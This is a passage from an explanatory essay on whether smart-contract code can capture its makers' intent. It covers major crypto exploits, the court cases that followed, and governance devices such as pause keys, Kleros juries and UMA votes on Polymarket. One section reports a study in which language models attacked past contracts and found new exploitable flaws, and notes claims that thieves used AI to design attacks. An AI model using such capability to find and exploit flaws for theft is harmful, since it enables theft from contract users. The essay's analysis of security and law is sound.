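For Binance's biggest Ethereum wallet, which held 64 different assets, the attackers used a faster method. Since 2025, an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign a note that lets a chosen program control it. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that each note must carry the wallet's next transaction number. This wallet's number changed every few seconds as customers withdrew money, so the attackers obtained signatures on 50 notes with consecutive numbers. The network ignored 49 of them, but one matched, and a single transaction then removed about $2.5 billion.

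Every part of the blockchain worked as its designers intended. The network treats a signed instruction as valid. This rule is meant to let owners control their own money, and a signature is normally good evidence of what the owner wants. The university in the parking experiment similarly used a licence plate as an easily checked sign of disability. A bank relies on signatures too, but a customer can later prove that one was forged.

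Here, too, companies intervened where they had kept the power to do so. Some of the stolen assets were stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes the attackers racing to swap them for ether before the issuers could freeze them. The first freezes came within an hour of the theft. TRM Labs estimates that issuers and the security council of another network froze nearly $2.7 billion, and that the attackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer.

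Other large thefts resembled Binance's in this respect. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, more than 40% of that year's losses, by getting its staff to approve a transaction that handed over control of a wallet. The thefts from Binance, Bitget, Drift and KelpDAO account for about 84% of the 2026 total, and TRM Labs classes all four as compromises of keys or infrastructure. The record losses of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that code misstates what people want, and better evidence that whoever supplies a program's inputs may be lying.

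### AI makes old contracts easier to attack

Finding a flaw like Truebit's used to take a skilled person days or weeks, so contracts with little money in them were hardly worth attacking. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic published a test of how far language models had changed this. They had ten models attack copies of 405 contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Together the models succeeded on just over half. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced attacks worth $4.6 million.

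The researchers also gave models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, which together would have earned an attacker $3,694. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, or about $1.22 per contract. One flaw was a missing word, which let a function meant only to calculate a reward also change the contract's records. Anyone could call it repeatedly to increase their own balance.

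A profit of $218 is small, but these models are now a year old, and later ones are much better at programming. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM Labs' view that the thieves behind the Drift and KelpDAO attacks in April appear to have used AI to choose their targets and design the attacks.

The number of hacks rose from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 207 in the first half of 2026, mainly because of smart-contract exploits, and the typical hack took only about $219,000. We would expect this if searching for vulnerabilities had become cheap enough to make small targets profitable. The figures don't prove that, because the number of contracts also grew, and TRM Labs itself gives that growth as the reason for the rise.

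Defenders can use the same models. Immunefi's platform paid researchers about $13.5 million for 837 genuine bugs in the first half of 2026, or roughly $16,000 each. A programmer can now have a model search a contract for a few dollars before releasing it. The models are much less help to the owners of a contract that nobody can change. Under final execution, its defences stay as they were at release while attackers keep improving. If a model finds a flaw in such a contract from 2021, the owners can only tell users to withdraw their money, and some may not see the warning before a thief finds the same flaw.

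### Did the code fail to express a purpose?

The DAO, Parity, Cetus and Truebit each contained a mistake that the programmers would have corrected at once if somebody had pointed it out. The DAO needed two lines swapped, Parity needed its set-up function run, Cetus needed a limit changed, and Truebit needed a newer version of its programming language. These four exploits therefore do not prove, as people often claim exploits do, that code cannot capture what its makers meant. Balancer needed more thought, but its missing requirement, that swapping a token back and forth must not make a profit, also fits in one line.

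Other attacks involve a purpose that is harder to write down. Beanstalk, a lending project, let members vote on how to use its money, in proportion to their deposits. A proposal could take effect after one day if it won two-thirds of the votes, so that committed members could act quickly in an emergency. In April 2022 an attacker proposed sending the project's money to their own account. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it, cast more than two-thirds of the votes, collected the project's money and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

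The code counted the votes correctly, but it had no way to detect that the voter had been a member for only a few seconds. A programmer can prevent this by counting only deposits made before the proposal, and many projects now do.

This fix would not have helped Compound, another lending project. In July 2024, a group of investors who had been acquiring its voting tokens proposed putting 499,000 of the project's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product the group ran. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. Critics called this an attack on the treasury, while supporters said they had won a vote. The group withdrew the proposal after the two sides made a deal.

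Another line of code would not have settled that argument, because the members disagreed about what voting was for, and each side could describe its position honestly. Company law has the same problem when a majority of shareholders votes to enrich itself, and it relies on courts to apply standards such as good faith afterwards. People also disagree about whether the attack on Mango Markets, in which a trader drove up the price of a token and borrowed against it, was cheating.

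| What went wrong | Examples | Could the code have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in the program | The DAO, Parity, Cetus, Truebit | Yes, with a small correction |
| A requirement nobody wrote down | Balancer, Beanstalk | Yes, if somebody had thought of it |
| A false message or misused signature | KelpDAO, Bybit, Binance | Only partly, since the code must trust some input |
| A dispute about the purpose | Compound | No, because the members did not agree on one |

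These are famous cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common each problem is. But they do show that slips are a strong argument against final execution, because the programmers were specialists with every reason to be careful and still lost the money. Slips don't count against encoding a rule and letting somebody correct the result, though people tend to run the two arguments together. If investors in The DAO could have appealed to a court with power over the ether, the bug would have cost them only legal fees.

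Experts have struggled to safely encode even "nobody may withdraw more than their share", and a bankruptcy code would be harder because a statute has more purposes than a wallet and they are harder to state. These failures don't prove that a legislature would fail, though, because smart contracts face the unusual danger of holding money that any stranger can take anonymously. An applicant for a family benefit has to identify herself, can usually gain only a limited amount, and may have to pay it back, so a bug in her favour would probably stay small and fixable. A bug that wrongly denies her the money is more likely to resemble the Parity freeze, because nobody profits from it and so there is no theft to draw attention to it.

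### Contracts that have never failed

Exploits attract more attention than smart contracts that work. Two contracts that have handled ether for years have never lost their users' money to a flaw in their code. The first, running since December 2017, wraps ether so that people can trade it in the same format as other tokens. It takes in ether, issues the same number of tokens, and pays the ether back on request. The second receives deposits from Ethereum's validators and has taken in tens of millions of ether since November 2020. It has no function for paying money out, so a thief has very few ways to steal from it.

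The losses from code are also modest relative to the whole sector. If DeFi held about $130 billion, as Bloomberg's headline suggests, then $209 million in six months is about 0.16% of the total, or roughly a third of one per cent a year. An investor hoping for high returns might accept that average, but a pension fund probably would not, particularly as the losses fall on a few users who lose everything while most lose nothing.

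A long record without incident, however, is weaker evidence that a contract is sound than it looks, because the contract may simply hold too little money to interest a thief. Truebit's contract went almost five years without anybody exploiting its flaw, and at the end of 2025 it would have counted as a survivor. The wrapping contract is more convincing, because it has held billions of dollars in full view of every attacker, and its few dozen lines are simple enough for a programmer to check in an afternoon. Few statutes have a purpose as simple as this contract's, which is to return one ether for each token, whatever the user's reasons and whatever has happened in the meantime.

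## What courts decided when code allowed what its makers did not intend

Someone who exploits a smart contract may be able to keep the money on the blockchain but still have to answer for it in court. If "code is law" in the strongest sense, they have a complete defence, because the program permitted everything they did. Since 2020, courts in Singapore, France and the United States have ruled on several cases in which software did something its makers had not intended. The side that profited often won, but on grounds from ordinary contract or criminal law.

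### A price 250 times too high

The earliest of these cases, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned trading software rather than a smart contract. Quoine ran a digital currency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that followed prices on other exchanges. In April 2017 its staff failed to update some of its systems, and the program stopped placing orders, leaving almost no orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, so it bought ether on their behalf at whatever price was available.

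The offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a backup price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it lacked market data. The real price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the real price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's written terms made a completed order irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Roughly speaking, a court can set aside a contract if one party misunderstood a basic term and the other party knew it. A program doesn't know anything, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges considered what the programmer knew at any time from writing the program until the trade. Maxime Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had picked the backup price to protect the firm and did not expect anyone to accept it by mistake.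 The majority also thought the customers had misunderstood how the exchange would work, not a term of the contract. The defence failed, and Quoine had to pay damages.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on seeing such a price, and any trader would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority let the program's output stand by enforcing a promise in Quoine's written terms, and it considered the programmer's state of mind first, so the result does not clearly support "code is law". If Boonen had set the price in the hope of catching customers when the exchange broke down, B2C2 might have lost with the same code. This makes the majority's test odd, because nobody can learn a programmer's hopes by reading a program. Mance's question is closer to the Law Commission's "reasonable coder". It works well for a price 250 times too high,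 but would be much harder to answer for a price that was wrong by 20%.

### The emergency withdrawal at Platypus

In 2023, a criminal court in Paris heard a case about a smart contract. Platypus, a trading and lending project on the Avalanche blockchain, let users deposit digital dollars and borrow its own currency, USP, against them. It also had an emergency function that returned a user's deposit after checking that their loan was within the permitted limit, but without checking that they had repaid it.

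In February 2023 a young Frenchman, Mohammed M., borrowed $44 million in digital dollars for a single transaction. He deposited them, borrowed about 42 million USP, then called the emergency function and got his whole deposit back. After repaying the $44 million, he still had the USP, which he exchanged for about $8.5 million of other users' money. Most of that money got stuck in his own program because he had forgotten to give it a way to send the money on.

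French police arrested Mohammed and his brother within days. Prosecutors accused Mohammed of gaining fraudulent access to a computer system and of swindling, and his brother of handling the proceeds. Mohammed said he was an ethical hacker who had meant to return the money for a reward.

The court acquitted both brothers in December 2023. It found no fraudulent access, because Platypus had opened its program to everyone. It also found no swindle, which requires some form of deception under French law, because the brother who used the program had only called a function that any user could call.

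Of these courts, this one came closest to accepting the code as permission, but the judges decided only that he had not committed the offences charged. A French acquittal does not give a defendant ownership of the money, and Platypus could still sue for it in a civil court.

### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg's attack on Mango Markets, another trading and lending platform, did not depend on a slip in the program. Mango lent money against the value of a user's account and took its prices from outside exchanges. In October 2022 Eisenberg opened two accounts and had one sell the other a bet on the price of Mango's own token. The bet covered more than 480 million tokens at about four cents each. He then bought the token on the exchanges that supplied Mango's prices. Few people traded it, so the price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour. At 50 cents, the account that had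 bet on a rise showed a profit of

480 million × ($0.50 − $0.04) ≈ $221 million.

Eisenberg's profit existed only as long as he kept buying, but Mango accepted it as security. He borrowed about $110 million of other users' assets against it and withdrew them, and the token's price collapsed. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* recounts that he admitted what he had done, maintained that it was legal and returned $67 million. Mango's members had voted to let him keep the rest and not to seek prosecution, but their vote did not bind the government, which arrested him in December.

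In April 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. The commodities charges failed on venue, because he had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not shown enough connection to New York. The wire fraud charge failed because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false or misleading statement important enough to influence the person who relies on it.

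Prosecutors had argued that anyone who presses a button marked "borrow" implies an intention to repay. But borrowers on Mango made no promise to repay. The platform lent automatically against whatever an account was worth at that moment, and it had no rule against pushing up a price. The price Eisenberg had created was also, briefly, the real market price.

So the judge did not hold that manipulating a token and borrowing against it is lawful. The commodities charges addressed manipulation directly, and he never decided whether the evidence supported them. When charges fail for improper venue, prosecutors can ordinarily try again in the right court. Mango's developers had also sued Eisenberg for the $47 million he kept, arguing that the members had made the deal under duress.

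### Catching the sandwich bots

In the next American case, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in April 2023 from the operators of "sandwich bots". These programs watch for a large order to buy a token, buy the token just before that order goes through, and sell straight afterwards at the higher price. Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, calls such bots annoying because ordinary traders end up paying more.

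The brothers baited trading bots with orders for tokens that hardly anybody traded. Suppose an exchange's pool holds 1 ether and 100 tokens, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts is always 100. A bot detects an order to spend 100 ether on tokens. The middle column below shows the trades the bot plans, and the right column shows the trades the brothers arrange.

| | The bot's plan | The brothers' version |
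|---|---|---|
| The bot buys | It pays 99 ether for 99 tokens | The same |
| The bait trader acts | Buys half a token for 100 ether | Sells 99 tokens for 99 ether |
| The bot sells its 99 tokens | It receives about 199 ether | It could get about half an ether |
| The bot's result | A gain of about 100 ether | A loss of almost 99 ether |

The brothers already owned the tokens they needed to sell, but it was difficult to sell them between the bot's purchase and its sale. A bot sends its purchase, the bait order and its sale as a bundle, and the network is supposed to carry out all three in that order or none of them.

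On Ethereum, a randomly chosen validator proposes each new block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the block for them. An intermediary called a relay shows the validator only a short summary, the block header. When the validator signs the header, the relay releases the full contents. A penalty is supposed to stop the validator from then rearranging the trades. Rearranging them would require signing a second header for the same position in the chain, and Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit for doing that.

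The brothers set up 16 validators with 529.5 ether, then worth about $880,000, according to the news site ForkLog. Given the number of validators on Ethereum at the time, one of the 16 could expect a turn to propose a block about every five days. When a turn came, the brothers sent the relay a signature on a header that could not belong to a valid block. A bug made the relay release the block's contents anyway. The brothers could then see the bots' trades, so they put their own sale in the middle and published a different block. People call the case a 12-second heist because Ethereum allows 12 seconds for each block, though the preparation took months.

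Flashbots, the organisation that maintains MEV-Boost, calls the person responsible "the attacker" in its *Post mortem April 3rd 2023 mev-boost relay incident*. It traces the validator's registration to 16 March and asks other researchers to help strengthen the software. The news site Protos reports that the brothers soon disclosed a different weakness to Flashbots under the name "Low Carb Crusader".

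### A jury that could not agree

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. At the trial in Manhattan in autumn 2025, the defence compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of $25 million exploit*. Baseball's rules allow a runner to take advantage of an inattentive opponent in this way. Prosecutor Danielle Kudla answered that no special law on blockchain fraud was needed, because nobody may lie for personal gain, whether by phone or on Ethereum.

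Both arguments assume an answer to the question the jurors had to decide. Stealing a base is legal because baseball's rules permit it, and Kudla's principle applies only if the brothers lied. The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "unlawful" and "misleading". After about three weeks of evidence they could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November. Blockworks' opinion piece *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes a note from the jurors, "Some cried. Many have not slept," and argues that such juries need more background information.

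Some of the difficulty was technical, and the court had picked highly educated jurors to deal with it. But a better explanation of relays would not have settled whether an unusual signature sent from one computer to another can be a lie.

### Judge Clarke's acquittal

The brothers asked Clarke to acquit them instead of holding a second trial. At a hearing in 2026, DL News reported, prosecutors said the brothers had acted deceptively in two ways, by switching the bait order from a purchase to a sale and by using an invalid signature to make the relay reveal the block. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that the bait orders contained no promise about where they would appear in the block, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal.

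The argument about the signature relied on what critics called the "honest validator" theory, which holds that anyone who takes part as a validator implies that they will behave as the system's designers expect. A validator who secretly plans otherwise is therefore deceiving people. Coin Center is a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users. Its *Amicus brief in support of Peraire-Bueno's objections* argued that aggressive competition is part of honest validation, that the law does not treat every loss as an injury, and that people need fair notice before the state punishes them. Ethereum has its own penalty for a validator who produces conflicting blocks. Another advocacy group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), offered the court a brief for the same side.

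A penalty for an act does not make the act permissible, just as a speeding fine does not make speeding legal. But prosecutors had to prove that the brothers lied, and showing that they broke a rule would not by itself prove that.

Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, ruling that the government had failed to prove any material misrepresentation. She reasoned that a signature on a block header "identifies which validator is proposing the block" so that Ethereum's economic incentives can work, but does not promise good behaviour. The signature shows whose deposit the network should take if something goes wrong. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compared the case with Eisenberg's.

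Clarke also accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. In this respect the brothers resemble the performer with the pet monkey in the restaurant experiments, who defeated a rule's purpose without violating its wording. But the restaurant rule was a law, while MEV-Boost's design was only what some programmers hoped their software would achieve. Congress had not made it a crime to frustrate those hopes.

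The judge found no fraud but left other questions about the conduct open. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she said the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The report also says she agreed with the defence that the trading was legitimate, which goes further than her quoted words.

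Anton's lawyer, Daniel Marks, blamed the prosecution on a basic misunderstanding of decentralised networks, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. The brothers will not face a retrial. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree. Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal like Eisenberg's, because an appeal court could restore the jury's guilty verdict. Clarke's reasoning will therefore stand in this case without review by a higher court, though it does not bind other judges.

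### Uranium Finance and a different statute

Forty days before Clarke's ruling, a jury in the same federal court convicted Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland who had exploited a smart contract. He attacked an exchange called Uranium Finance twice in April 2021. The first time, he repeated a series of transactions that paid him more rewards than he was due, until he had taken about $1.4 million. Uranium then agreed to let him keep about $386,000 as a "bug bounty" if he returned the rest. Prosecutors called the bounty a sham that he had extorted.

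The second attack took about $53.3 million from 26 pools and forced Uranium to close. Its pools used the same kind of pricing rule as the one in the sandwich example, where the two amounts multiplied together must not fall. To deal with fees, the program scaled up each amount by 10,000 before checking the result. But it compared the result with an old figure in which each amount had been scaled up by only 1,000. The check was therefore too lenient by a factor of

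(10,000 ÷ 1,000)² = 100.

A pool that should have kept the product of its token balances at 100 would accept any trade that left that product above 1. Somebody could put in almost nothing and take out most of the pool's tokens. The mistake was like those in The DAO and Cetus, and adding one zero to the code would have fixed it.

*Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists one count of computer fraud and one of money laundering against Spalletta, but none of wire fraud. Robert Morris was convicted under an earlier version of the computer fraud statute for releasing his worm. The statute covers, among other conduct, sending a program or command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. Prosecutors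 can prove this offence without showing that anyone said anything false.

The defence argued that the exploit fell outside those words. In July 2026 Spalletta told Judge Jed Rakoff that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. The case went to trial anyway. His lawyers questioned whether the government could show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", and then argued that the exchange had suffered no "damage", according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The argument about damage is a serious one, because Uranium's program did what its instructions specified and still worked the same way afterwards, except that it had no money left.

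The jury convicted Spalletta on both counts on 7 October after about two hours, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. His own messages probably hurt his defence. He had written to someone, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it", and called the affair a "crypto heist". He spent part of the money on rare trading cards, including one that cost about $500,000, according to WCBM's *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (2026).

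A jury gives no reasons, so the verdict does not settle what "damage" means when somebody uses a smart contract in a way its makers did not intend. An appeal court could still agree with Spalletta on that point. But the argument that the code allowed it did not persuade the 12 jurors, even though the code did allow what happened at Uranium, just as it had at Mango.

### Medjedovic and the demand for a company

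Another American indictment includes both kinds of charge against Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematician accused of taking about $65 million from the projects Indexed Finance in 2021 and KyberSwap in 2023.

Indexed Finance sold shares in baskets of tokens. To save computation, its program estimated a basket's total value from the amount of a single token the basket held. According to the indictment and public accounts of the attack, Medjedovic, then 18, borrowed a large sum and bought nearly all of that token from the basket, so the program behaved as though the basket was almost empty. He could then acquire shares very cheaply and exchange them for the remaining tokens. At KyberSwap, he allegedly made precisely calculated trades that caused the program to count the same money twice.

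An investor sued him in Ontario over the first attack, and in December 2021 a court there ordered him to hand over the disputed tokens for safekeeping until it could decide who owned them. He did not appear, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest. The judge could order the handover without settling whether "code is law" because the investor had a serious claim and the tokens might disappear.

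Prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed their charges against Medjedovic in February 2025, when he was still at large. The charges include wire fraud, damage to a protected computer, money laundering and attempted extortion. The wire fraud charge would raise the question on which Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos won, since the alleged lies consist of trades. The computer damage charge is more like the one against Spalletta. The extortion charge hardly depends on the code. After the KyberSwap attack, Medjedovic allegedly offered to return half the money if its owners gave him control of the company behind the exchange. A court that considered every trade legal would still have to decide whether that demand was a crime.

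### How interpretation helped the defendants

The American judges did not defer to code, although supporters of "code is law" could celebrate the acquittals. Nobody disputed that Ethereum had accepted the brothers' block, and if valid execution had been enough, Clarke could have stopped there. Instead she had to work out what "fraud" means, what a signature on a block header conveys, and what other people on the network would understand by it. Subramanian similarly had to work out what "borrow" means.

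The wire fraud statute prohibits any "scheme or artifice to defraud" but does not mention materiality, the element that helped protect the three defendants, who had exploited the literal meaning of code. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors must prove a misrepresentation was material, because "defraud" already had a settled meaning in older law when Congress used the word. A programmer who encoded only the words of the statute would have left out this requirement.

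These rulings also depended on writing outside the code, or on its absence. Quoine lost because its terms made trades irreversible. Clarke and Subramanian both noted the lack of rules against what the defendants had done. If Mango had required borrowers to state that they had not manipulated the price of their collateral, the same transactions through the same code could have been fraud. Projects that leave out written terms because they trust the code may give up protection they would want after an attack. The DAO had gone further and declared its code final. No court ever ruled on the attack, but that declaration would have given the attacker a better argument than Eisenberg had.

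### A market without rules, or the wrong charge?

Crypto lawyers read the Peraire-Bueno acquittal as the judge respecting a market whose participants had chosen to let software supply the only rules. Everyone who runs a sandwich bot knows that other participants will take their money if they can. Nobody signs terms of use, and no regulator has written rules for the order of trades in a block. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center had feared that a conviction would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

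Clarke's opinion gives this some support, since she pointed out that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". It also fits fraud law, because whether a signal misleads people depends on what they have reason to expect. A statement that is a legitimate bluff in poker might be fraud in a prospectus.

On the other reading, prosecutors chose a statute that did not fit. Wire fraud requires deception, and an exploit often deceives no one, because the attacker gives a program valid instructions and the program executes them. On this view, the acquittals show a gap in the charges, and perhaps in the law, but not that the conduct was permissible. Clarke's reference to "uncharged crimes" fits this reading, as does the fact that Eisenberg's commodities convictions were overturned only on venue. Spalletta's conviction fits it best. Uranium, like Mango, was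 an automatic exchange that anyone could use, yet a jury took two hours to convict him under a statute that does not require deception.

The second reading explains more of the results, though the two are compatible. Market custom helps determine whether someone lied, but whether the case requires a lie at all depends on the choice of statute. Spalletta's victims were also different because they had deposited money in an exchange and were not trying to outwit anybody. That may well have influenced the jury, although the computer fraud statute also protects aggressive traders' computers.

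The outcome of a computer fraud charge against the Peraire-Buenos would have been harder to predict. A prosecutor could argue that the relay was built to keep a block's contents secret until it received a proper signature, and that the brothers used a false signature to obtain them. That seems closer to entering a system without permission than anything Eisenberg did. The defence would answer, as the Paris court reasoned about Platypus, that the relay was open to every validator and released the contents under its own rules. A judge would then have to decide whether "authorisation" covers whatever the program accepts or only what its makers meant it to accept.

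Legislators could close part of the gap by making it an offence to take assets through an obvious fault in a program. They would have to define "obvious fault" so that it covered Uranium's missing zero but not every clever trade, and a jury would have to apply the definition afterwards. Regulators could instead write trading rules for blockchains, which would give later defendants the fair notice that Coin Center asked for. In the meantime, victims can sue in the civil courts, where they do not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and may not have to prove that anyone lied. If they can find out who took their money, a claim that somebody has unjustly kept it might succeed where the fraud charge failed.

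## How smart-contract systems have brought human judgment back in

Victims of an exploit can sue only after the money is gone, so many builders of smart contracts have given someone the power to correct the code, or have left the hardest question for people to answer before the code pays out. Either way, users have to trust those people, and blockchains were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

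### Keys that pause or change a contract

The simplest device is a pause key. Each function in the program first checks a true-or-false value, named something like "paused", and stops if it is true. Only the holder of a particular secret key can change that value.

An upgrade key lets its holder change the rules themselves. If a contract fetches its instructions from a second contract, the key holder can fix a bug by publishing a corrected version of the second and switching the first contract to it. With such a key, Parity could have connected its 587 frozen wallets to a working library in an afternoon.

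But someone who can replace the instructions can also write new ones that send all the money to themselves. Builders usually limit this power by requiring, say, three of five key holders to sign, or by delaying each upgrade for two days so that users who dislike it can withdraw. Since a thief can take the money in minutes, a project may delay upgrades but allow an immediate pause. A dishonest holder of the pause key could then freeze the money but not take it. Balancer let the power to pause many of its pools expire after a set period, so its team could no longer pause the older pools when the attacker struck in 2025.

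Some projects let token holders vote on upgrades instead. This takes control away from the small group of key holders but gives it to whoever can buy or borrow enough votes, as happened at Beanstalk and Compound.

### Written terms beside the code

The parties can also leave the code alone and put the remedy in a written agreement. Suppose the late-delivery program has no input for storms, but the buyer and seller also sign an agreement in English that excuses delays caused by force majeure, prevails over the code, and requires the buyer to return any payment the seller did not owe. If a storm delays delivery by four weeks, the program still sends the buyer £21,000, but the seller can sue to get it back. The parties can store a digital fingerprint of the agreement in the program, so that neither can later pass off a different version as the original.

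This hybrid turns final execution into automated application without giving anybody a key. It works only if the parties can find each other. The buyer holds the money during the dispute, so the seller may never recover it if the buyer goes bankrupt.

In other hybrids, people apply the written terms before the code pays. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A smart contract holds the money, but each market has a written rule that defines the event and often names the sources used to settle it (*Whether Is Not When*, 2026). Somebody has to apply that rule and report the answer to the contract.

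### Kleros and its juries

Kleros, a dispute-resolution system on Ethereum, recruits jurors for this kind of work. Candidates deposit Kleros tokens, and a program draws jurors from among them at random, favouring those with larger deposits. In the late-delivery contract, the parties could upload weather reports and port notices, and three jurors would vote on whether the storm was force majeure. The smart contract would then pay according to the majority's verdict.

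The loser can pay to appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so the jury grows from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. At, say, $50 per juror, the first jury costs $150 and the fourth $1,550, which is too much for many small disputes.

Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and the others lose part of their deposits. The program can't verify which jurors are right, so it rewards agreement, on the assumption that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. That assumption is reasonable if the question is whether a parcel arrived, but if it is what weather a sensible seller would have foreseen, a juror may earn more by guessing the popular answer than by studying the evidence. The jurors also can't compel a witness to appear.

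Kleros can still be useful for disputes too small for a court, and it can also work with courts. In a rental dispute in Mexico, an arbitrator adopted a Kleros jury's decision in a formal award, which a court then enforced.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Polymarket relies on UMA, an oracle that accepts a reported answer unless somebody objects. In the usual procedure, described by the trading site NexusFi, a proposer submits an answer with a $750 bond, and anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting the same amount. After a first dispute, the process restarts with a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to holders of UMA's token.

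Each voter's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have deposited. Voters submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy the others. The vote takes two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their deposit.

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market with the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Ukraine's president had worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion, and a television correspondent had criticised him for it at the White House in February. According to Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), the answer was "Yes" if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit by 30 June and credible reporting confirmed it, but the rule did not define a suit.

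In late June Zelensky attended a NATO summit in what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Bettors proposed "Yes", others disputed it, and UMA's voters considered the question three times. PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | Yes | No suit yet | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% |
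| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% |

The market closed as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. That figure counts a share every time somebody resells it, so less than $242 million depended on the outcome.

The "Yes" bettors had a good argument from the rule's wording. Vuk Digital, which took their side, counted more than 50 news outlets that had called the outfit a suit, and noted that Polymarket had too. If the count is right, voters who relied on their own idea of a suit were ignoring the rule's reference to credible reporting.

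The "No" bettors relied on precedent. Bankless (2025) reports that an identical market had closed as "No" in May, although Zelensky had worn a similar black outfit while it was open. Someone who knew about that decision could reasonably have bet on the same answer in June. Also, a journalist who writes "suit" in a caption isn't deciding whether a jacket meets the terms of a bet.

UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, which made the precedent more powerful. Once the May market had closed as "No", a voter who thought the outfit was a suit could expect the majority to vote "No", and would lose money by disagreeing. The 93% to 5% vote may therefore overstate how many voters thought he hadn't worn a suit.

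### Voters who had placed bets

Losing bettors accused UMA's largest holders of deciding the market for their own profit. One called it "the biggest scam in Polymarket history", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. These accusations don't prove that the voters had bet on this market, but there is good evidence that the conflict of interest is common. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

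A few holders also have most of the votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a result. One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted voting on markets in which he had bets. He told the *Journal* that the only choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Courts face the same difficulty in technical cases, so they have experts testify and a disinterested judge decide. UMA can't easily disqualify voters for their bets because their identities are unknown.

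Token votes can also get plain facts wrong. In March 2025 a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, report that UMA settled it as "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. They also explain how a trader could profit from such a mistake. Shares in an answer that is nearly certain to lose cost almost nothing, so a trader could buy a million of them at two cents each, swing the vote and collect $1 million for $20,000 plus the cost of controlling the vote.

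### The sale of 32 bitcoins

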